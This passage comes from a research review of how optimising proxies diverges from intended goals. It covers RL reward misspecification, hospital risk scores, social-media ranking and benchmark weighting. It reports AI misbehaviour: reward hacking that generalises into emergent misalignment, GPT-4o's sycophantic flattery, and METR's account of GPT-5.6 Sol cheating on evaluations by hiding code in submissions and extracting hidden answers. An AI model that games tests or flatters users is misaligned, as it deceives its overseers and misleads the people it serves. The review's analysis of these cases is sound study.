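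The other simulations give weaker evidence of effort substitution. In the pandemic simulation, the agent set the level of social distancing rules under a proxy that omitted their political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, when few people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but raised the political cost. Pan and colleagues did not show that the agent had moved a fixed resource away from limiting that cost.

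In the blood sugar simulation, larger networks gave patients more insulin and reduced their risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true objective as the patient's expected cost. They price insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the prevented visits saved. A patient who cares mainly about health might have preferred the larger networks' treatment.

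With the remaining four proxies, larger networks did no harm. In the Atari game, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored higher as their networks grew, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints, although some exploited a fault in the simulator. Training time is another kind of capability that matters. When a proxy for the same game gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

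Most of the proxies that did harm had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even after training, so they were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues calculated each correlation from 30 simulated episodes under a single policy. Like the correlation in Gibbons's earnings example, such a correlation is weak evidence of what happens once behaviour changes.

These results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. The experiments are hard to compare because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of model, both trained on human demonstrations before optimisation, while Pan and colleagues trained agents from random parameters over a much wider range of sizes. Together, the studies suggest that greater capability can make a flawed proxy more harmful, but they do not show that it generally does.

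Sudden changes also make small-scale tests less useful, since a designer who extrapolates from smaller networks will miss them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Tests, rubrics and what else a model learns

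By 2026, reward models trained on human choices were one of several ways to score a language model during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares them with AI judges and automatic checks. An AI judge may grade answers against a written rubric. An automatic check might run tests on the model's code or compare its answer to a mathematical problem with the correct one.

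Each scoring method misses something different. A reward model may learn to favour the style of answers that people liked. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots to the model it grades. Automatic checks are more objective but usually cover only the result. A model that guesses the right answer and then invents the reasoning earns the same reward as one that solves the problem correctly, so training does not favour honest reasoning.

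Wang, Tian and colleagues propose that reward hacking arises because an evaluator compresses many qualities into one score, training optimises that score strongly, and the model and the evaluator adapt to each other. They call the result inevitable. The hypothesis describes the known cases well, but four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues wrote did not lower the true reward as networks grew. The hypothesis would be more informative if it predicted which proxies fail and at what level of optimisation.

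Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The survey also includes behaviour those curves did not cover, in which models influence the judge or interfere with the tests, records or tools that produce the score. This is gaming, but it need not involve effort substitution, because a model can earn its reward without doing the task even when nothing else competes for its resources.

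Exploiting a reward may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task on which a model was trained. In an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, language models trained to imitate examples of insecure code, without rewards, also gave malicious advice and produced text saying that humans should be enslaved.

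According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the Anthropic researchers used coding environments from the company's actual training. They combined reinforcement learning with synthetic-document finetuning, further training on artificial texts written to give a model particular information or beliefs. The model that learned to exploit its rewards also showed strong and consistent emergent misalignment.

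The same article reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to exploit rewards in certain contexts and sometimes found new ways to do so in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. The contrast with Anthropic's result suggests that the synthetic documents may have contributed to that result, but establishing this would require a test that changes only the documents and keeps the model and environments the same.

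Later work examined possible remedies. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic-document finetuning does not protect a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Its experiments also use "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that some environments have flaws. One version asks the model to exploit these flaws to help the developers find them. The idea is that a model that exploits a reward with permission may not learn to act against its developers' wishes in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model passes ordinary safety tests but still misbehaves when particular features appear in the context.

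The multitask model does not predict this kind of harm, because the malicious advice does not result from writing code using up a resource that good advice needs. The Indian schools are a closer comparison, since rewards for some subjects there also affected results in others. Those results improved, however, whereas what the trained model learned on the rewarded task made its other behaviour worse.

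### A classifier that has to learn and choose

In all these experiments, the system optimised something other than the intended objective. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that training on the intended objective can also give worse results.

Autor and colleagues' main example is software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. Missing a case may be, say, 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Engineers often build this difference into the training loss, the number that training minimises, by giving pneumonia images 99 times the weight of others. Autor and colleagues point out that the loss then affects both how the classifier learns to tell the images apart and what it predicts given what it has learned.

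A standard loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class y. Its average is lowest when the predictions match the true probabilities. If each class has a weight w_y, the loss becomes −w_y log p_y, and the best prediction for a class with a true probability of q_y becomes

p_y = w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k,

where the sum covers all classes k. With two classes and weights of 99 and 1, an X-ray with a 5 per cent chance of showing pneumonia should receive a prediction of 84 per cent. This is correct for choosing. The prediction passes 50 per cent when the true probability passes 1 per cent, which is where the expected cost of missing a case equals that of a false alarm.

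A larger class weight has a different effect on learning. The marginal loss for class y is −w_y log p_y. Increasing w_y raises the first factor, but it also pushes p_y towards 1, where the logarithm is close to zero. When pneumonia has the larger weight, the classifier can get a low loss by predicting it for almost every uncertain case, so additional information reduces the loss by less.

Suppose that a classifier gives a group of X-rays a 50 per cent chance of showing pneumonia. With further learning, it could separate them into two equal groups with chances of 10 and 90 per cent. This would reduce the average unweighted loss on these X-rays by 53 per cent. Under the weighted loss, the prediction would move only from 99 per cent to 92 per cent for one group and 99.9 per cent for the other, and the loss would fall by 31 per cent. In the extreme case where only pneumonia images count, the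 classifier should predict pneumonia every time, and further learning cannot reduce the loss. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not help, because engineers would offset it by training in smaller steps.

Autor and colleagues propose separating the tasks. The engineer trains the classifier with the unweighted loss, so that it learns the probabilities as well as it can, and then applies the formula above to its predictions. They prove a more general version of the formula for cases where the harm from an error depends on which wrong class the classifier chooses. A hospital that weighs errors differently can use the same classifier and change only the final step.

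They compared the two methods on two standard tasks. For the first, they used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and a type of neural network that earlier researchers had used on the same images. For the second, they used a transformer with 86 million parameters to classify small photographs in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections, which have 10 and 100 classes. In most tests they gave one class 99 times the weight of the others. They also ran one X-ray test with weights that made rare diseases count as much as common ones. They trained each version five times.

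The table gives averages over the five runs. The same weighted loss applies to both methods, and lower is better. The value of the decisions is the weighted benefit of correct classifications, and higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weighting afterwards | Reduction in loss | Value of decisions, weighted training | Value of decisions, weighting afterwards |
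|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All diseases, balanced | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
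| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighting after training produced a lower loss than weighted training in every test, and in every test except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The effect on decisions was much smaller, since a change in a probability affects a decision only if it changes the class that the classifier chooses. For cats, for example, the loss fell by 27 per cent from a very low starting point, which barely affected the decisions. Decisions improved most for pneumonia, by 5.8 per cent, but this result is noisier because the images include few pneumonia cases.

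The comparison uses the point in each training run that performed best on the test images, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they would in practice. Adjusting the predictions is also essential. On the pneumonia task, an unweighted classifier without this adjustment did worse than one trained with weighting.

The results are good evidence that weighted training can backfire, but weaker evidence of why. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting makes learning more valuable at extreme probabilities. If the classifier could split X-rays with a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia into groups with chances of 0.1 and 1.9 per cent, the weighted loss would fall by 21 per cent and the unweighted loss by only 9 per cent. Many of the training images may fall in this range, since only 0.3 per cent of them show pneumonia. The two-class version of their model therefore does not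 clearly predict the pneumonia result.

The result may also have a statistical explanation. Heavy weights make it depend on a few images, roughly 190 for pneumonia, and their peculiarities. Autor and colleagues consider a related argument from regression theory, that unweighted estimates are more precise when errors are equally variable. They reply that this argument would predict better results from unweighted training even without the final adjustment, which they did not find. But an unweighted classifier could estimate the true probabilities more precisely and still need the adjustment, because the weighted loss rewards predictions that differ from the true probabilities. Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating the comparison with many more images of the rare class.

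Autor and colleagues also use two tasks differently than Holmstrom and Milgrom do. In the multitask model, drill and discussion compete for a teacher's time. In the classifier, the difficulty is that one loss function has to provide the incentives for both learning and choosing. The two tasks do not compete for anything, and the experiments do not show training steps or network capacity moving from one to the other. The engineer can avoid the difficulty by leaving the choice to a formula, but a school that wants more discussion cannot use a formula to replace the teacher's drill.

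## Studies of deployed decision systems

The X-ray classifiers learned from images labelled with the diseases that doctors wanted to find. Organisations that deploy prediction software often have no labels for the outcome they care about. They train the software to predict something they already record, such as spending, arrests or clicks, and then act as if it had predicted that outcome.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

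American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using its scores, the target it predicted, and the patients' later costs and health records. Outside researchers rarely get all of this data for a commercial product.

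The sample covered insured patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. For its programme, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the predictions only against costs, the software's target, would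 have found little wrong.

The gap in illness arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

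"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates how selection was affected by the disparity in health between Black and white patients with the same risk score. It simulates replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores rises from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation uses patients' recorded illnesses, which software would have to predict in advance, so the result is a better measure of the disparity than of what a hospital could achieve.

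In a second test, closer to a practical remedy, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only the target. One target was avoidable costs, meaning the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each predictor ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target of the predictor | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
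|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. This group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending than the group selected by cost, but for almost as much of its avoidable spending. Because the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, a hospital that made this switch would give up little of its potential savings.

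The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same kind of data and training, reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the choice of target caused most of the disparity. It does not show that anyone's health improved, because no one had yet used the new scores to guide care.

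The count of illnesses is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed. Black patients in the sample had more recorded illnesses than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 versus 4.9). If they also had more undiagnosed illnesses, the true disparity was larger than the measured one.

### A wrong target without a shift of effort

This case supports the claim that an available measure can miss something valuable. It provides no evidence that rewarding a measure draws effort away from what is unmeasured, because no agent moved effort from one task to another. The patients did not change their behaviour to raise their scores, and predicting costs did not use up capacity that the software needed to account for illness.

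The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is closer to Gibbons's distortion model, where actions need not compete. Suppose a programme has one place left. One patient has five chronic conditions and will cost $9,000 next year, while another has four and will cost $10,000. If the place goes to the patient with the higher predicted cost, a perfect prediction will give it to the healthier patient. The predictor that Obermeyer and colleagues fitted to the hospital's own costs selected a group that was 14.1 per cent Black, compared with 17.7 per cent for the commercial software. This is consistent with a closer fit to costs worsening the disparity, although the two figures come from different sets of patients.

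A mislabelled target and a multitask distortion both involve a scarce resource, in this case places in the programme, and a measure that agrees with the goal on average but departs from it systematically. Costs and illness correlate strongly because sicker people usually need more care. The correlation makes the problem easy to miss because it gives little information about which patients the errors affect.

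The remedies differ, however. A school with a poor test can limit the harm by cutting the bonus, but a hospital has to predict something other than costs, because predicting costs less accurately would only make its selection more haphazard. A multitask problem could still develop if clinics learned to raise their patients' scores, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not study whether any did.

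### How often the target differs from the goal

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) looked for similar gaps in other fields. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They found 47 possible examples in 387 news stories, papers, competition pages and other documents, and chose eight for close study.

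Software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial is meant to predict crime, but its data record arrests. Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so two people who commit the same offence may not be equally likely to have an arrest on record. Hiring software predicts sales for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. None of these measures covers all of job performance. A sales representative may close many deals while being rude to customers and unhelpful to colleagues, and the employer may lose sales over time.

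Wang, Kapoor and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of a mismatch between target and goal in all eight cases, but this does not mean that every deployed system has a serious mismatch. They chose the cases because the decisions were important, the systems widespread and the documentation adequate, rather than at random. Their standard is also easy to meet, since they hold that some mismatch will almost always exist when nobody can observe the goal directly.

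The size of the gap between a proxy and its intended target matters more than the number of systems that have such a gap, but few studies can measure it. Obermeyer and colleagues could because the hospital had records of blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills. Auditors of a system that predicts arrests have no comparable record of the crimes people committed.

### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

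Feed-ranking systems optimise for behaviour they can influence. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. In a stylised model of a feed, optimising two attributes eventually reduced community well-being to zero, but studies of real feeds find smaller and more mixed effects.

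*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter from February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking relative to chronological order, in standard deviations.

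| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents (both +0.24). It left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17) but slightly happier (+0.12).

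Twitter's own randomised tests had already shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. This gain in the proxy came with slightly higher stated satisfaction with tweets overall, but lower satisfaction with political tweets. A company that measured only overall satisfaction would have seen the small improvement and missed the decline for political tweets.

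Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed roughly the same, and users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it and did not show users more tweets from their own side.

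Stated preferences are therefore another proxy, and a person may sincerely want a feed that others would consider bad for public debate. The comparison is also exploratory. The pool held only about twenty tweets per user, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. A platform could search a far larger pool, which might contain more civil posts from opponents.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

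The audit recorded immediate reactions to single tweets, and these reactions may not last. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one. The users engaged less with the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments on the two platforms reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and they also showed no such effect.

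In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could study switches in both directions.

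Among users who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved a combined index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). These users became more likely, for example, to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed partisanship, life satisfaction or affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one).

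The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. Of the users who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. People who had followed such accounts under the algorithm tended to keep following them after switching it off. However, the two halves of the experiment involved different kinds of people. Only about 1,200 participants had chosen the chronological feed over the platform's default, and they may respond differently to an algorithm from users who kept the default.

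A platform could instead keep an algorithmic feed and change what it favours. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ways of doing this on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their browser extension altered the feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 participants either kept the platforms' own rankings or received one of these alternatives:

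- a ranking that favoured "bridging" posts, which a classifier had scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- the same ranking with a penalty for insults, moral outrage and similar content
- political posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- additional news from credible sources across the political spectrum

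On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a scale of 0 to 100. This gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved polarising posts down the feed, found a change of 2.1 degrees.

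The effect on engagement varied by platform. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a less polarising feed need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. The result for X supports this conclusion, while those for Facebook and Reddit suggest a small loss of engagement. In multitask terms, whether reducing polarisation competes with engagement appears to depend on the platform.

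Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents or support for partisan violence. Only three of the ten outcomes specified in advance changed significantly, and the effect on polarisation was significant at the 5 per cent level but very small. Of the individual rankings, only the one that penalised toxic posts and the one that added news reduced polarisation significantly.

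### How publishers respond

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, so publishers had no reason to write differently, as they would if a ranking applied to everyone. Because publishers have limited time and staff, such a ranking could lead newsrooms to shift effort from reporting to whatever it favours, similar to the effort substitution seen among employees.

Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in January 2018, giving more weight to posts likely to prompt comments and conversations between friends and family, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, that the company's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. The documents are reasonable evidence that some publishers adapted to the new measure, but much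 weaker evidence of how far it changed public debate, because the new ranking applied to every publisher at once, leaving no comparison group.

If publishers do adapt, comparing two feeds at one moment can understate the harm done by engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that posts by people who have learned to write for the algorithm also fill the chronological feed. Such a comparison could also understate the benefits of alternative rankings. Stray and colleagues expect polarisation to fall further if a platform adopts a ranking like theirs for everyone, partly because creators would gain from posting different content. But creators might also learn to imitate the features that the classifiers reward, and an experiment with a browser extension cannot show which response would dominate.

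### Disputed goals and imperfect alternatives

People affected by a deployed proxy may disagree about what its intended objective should be. The police may want to issue more speeding tickets while the public wants safer roads. In the experiment on X, opinions shifted in a conservative direction, which some people would consider a loss and others a gain. The shift shows that the ranking affected more than engagement, but not that users were worse off.

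*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the categories that public officials use to decide who gets priority for housing vouchers. These categories reflect a loose mixture of aims, including meeting health needs, favouring people with local ties and helping those whom officials consider deserving. Using a model that accurately predicts one outcome, such as future homelessness, would settle a disagreement about these aims that the old rules had left open.

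The alternative to an algorithm is seldom a direct measure of the goal. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would use without the software, usually eligibility rules, human discretion or both. Human judgement can be noisy, biased and expensive. Chronological feeds follow a rule with its own distortion, because an account that posts twenty times a day takes up more of the feed than one that posts once.

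In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the final enrolment decision for many patients. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness in each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the software's bias. But they had seen its scores before they decided, so the comparison does not show whom they would have chosen without them.

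New Jersey introduced an algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017, and pretrial detention fell considerably. Liu and colleagues caution that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider criminal justice reforms. Judges who disagree with the aims of a reform may also ignore the scores.

Even a well-chosen target does not guarantee better outcomes. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-assisted advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no benefit. Software may correctly identify a student as likely to leave, but extra tutoring will not help if the student is moving to another city. The hospital's programme rested on a similar assumption, that the sickest patients would benefit most.

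Past decisions can also hide the need for help. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a hospital readmission algorithm that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals more often put them in intensive care. A hospital that gave them ordinary care because of their low scores would have withdrawn the treatment that had kept their risk down.

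## Reports on language models and the benchmarks that rank them

Developers of large language models release much less data than Obermeyer and colleagues had for the hospital software. Most public information about the rewards used to train a model comes from its developer or from testers the developer invited.

### A chatbot that learned to flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

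OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

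OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. If user ratings make up a share t of the total reward, the frank answer earns 0.8 − 0.2t and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3t, so training favours flattery once t exceeds 0.4.

Two changes can also pass when tested separately but fail when combined. With t at 0.35, the frank answer still wins by 0.73 to 0.705. Suppose a change to memory then makes flattery more personal and raises users' rating of it to 1. This change would not affect training if the reward left out user ratings, but because the reward includes them, the flattering answer now wins by 0.74 to 0.73.

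The case resembles the multitask model because the reward covered several qualities, user approval was easy to measure, and giving approval more weight reduced the relative weight on everything else. The scarce resource would be the answer, since one reply cannot both endorse a bad plan and warn against it. But many answers can be both pleasant and accurate, and OpenAI does not report that the model got worse at mathematics or coding. OpenAI's account fits Gibbons's distortion model at least as well, because the new signal changed the mix of qualities that the reward favoured.

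The timing of the feedback may have mattered too. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this account, a thumbs-up is a surrogate for whether the user will be glad of the advice later. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help when users come to regret the advice, but less when they remain content with a flattering adviser.

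Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, where it did well, and in an A/B test with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

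The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because its metrics included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, even if its answers have become worse in other ways. The expert testers were the only people in the process who noticed something wrong, but their impressions carried less weight than the numbers.

OpenAI's admission is good evidence that it released a model that flattered users too much, but much weaker evidence of the cause. Several parts of the training changed at once, and OpenAI published no comparison between versions trained with and without the user ratings. It also gave no figures for how often either version flattered people, so outsiders can't judge the size of the change. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It noticed this fault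 within days because it was obvious, but a smaller shift in the same direction could have passed unnoticed.

### When cheating makes a test unreadable

A model can also game the tests that people use to judge it. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported such a case in June 2026 after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

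METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

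| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three honestly and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers discard the cheating attempts and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Depending on the scoring rule, these tasks are therefore beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or within it.

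None of the three rules measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks, and counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as working it out. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve, but it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

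METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. More attempts would narrow the confidence interval under each rule, but they would not show which rule is right. In Baker's terms, the problem is distortion. The cheating is also an example of gaming without effort substitution, because nothing suggests that it took resources from another task.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

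The cheating rate is itself an imperfect measure. It covers only the cheating that METR detected, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect it. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI shared incidents from its own monitoring. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to act mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

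### The laboratory as the agent

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, also give developers a score to maximise. A high rank attracts attention and customers, so a laboratory has a reason to spend money on whatever raises its score. Most benchmarks give every question, or item, the same weight. Haupt and colleagues, writing in May 2026, treat the benchmark's designer as the principal and the laboratory as the agent, and ask which weights would lead the laboratory to do the most good.

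Their answer, which generalises Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, is

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

- v lists the weight that the benchmark should give each item.
- w lists how much society values a higher score on each item.
- M describes how easily the laboratory can improve the items. It equals AC⁻¹Aᵀ, where A records how much each training activity raises each item's score and C contains the costs of those activities.
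- Σ contains the variances and covariances of the luck in the item scores, such as differences between training runs that started from different random numbers.
- r is the laboratory's aversion to risk.

The laboratory chooses how much to spend on activities such as pretraining, which teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and finetuning, which trains it further on examples of good answers. When the laboratory responds optimally to the weights, the items improve by Mv on average. The designer balances the value of that improvement against cost and risk, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

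For a single item, the formula becomes v = xw/(x + rs), where x is how easy the item is to improve and s is the variance of its noise. If w and r are both 1, an item with x = 4 and s = 1 should get a weight of 0.8. Its weight falls to 0.5 if it becomes harder to improve (x = 1) or noisier (s = 4).

Items also affect one another's weights. Suppose society values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 0, but one training activity raises both equally. Let x and r be 1, and the noise be 4 for item 1 and 1 for item 2. The best weights are then 0.11 for item 1 and 0.44 for item 2. Item 2 gets four times the weight, despite having no value itself, because it measures the useful work more precisely. This weighting works only while the laboratory cannot raise item 2 alone.

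Haupt and colleagues then estimate the formula's inputs for OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. It includes MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

The social value scores are based on a survey of 1,500 workers, who said which of their tasks they would like AI to automate and where they would like people to stay involved. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 matched each benchmark item to the five most relevant kinds of work. An item scores highly if workers want AI in those kinds of work.

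Ease of improvement is estimated for each item using versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that differ in the amount of pretraining, finetuning or reinforcement learning. The estimates measure how much each activity raises the chance of a correct answer, and the amounts of each activity are then converted into dollars.

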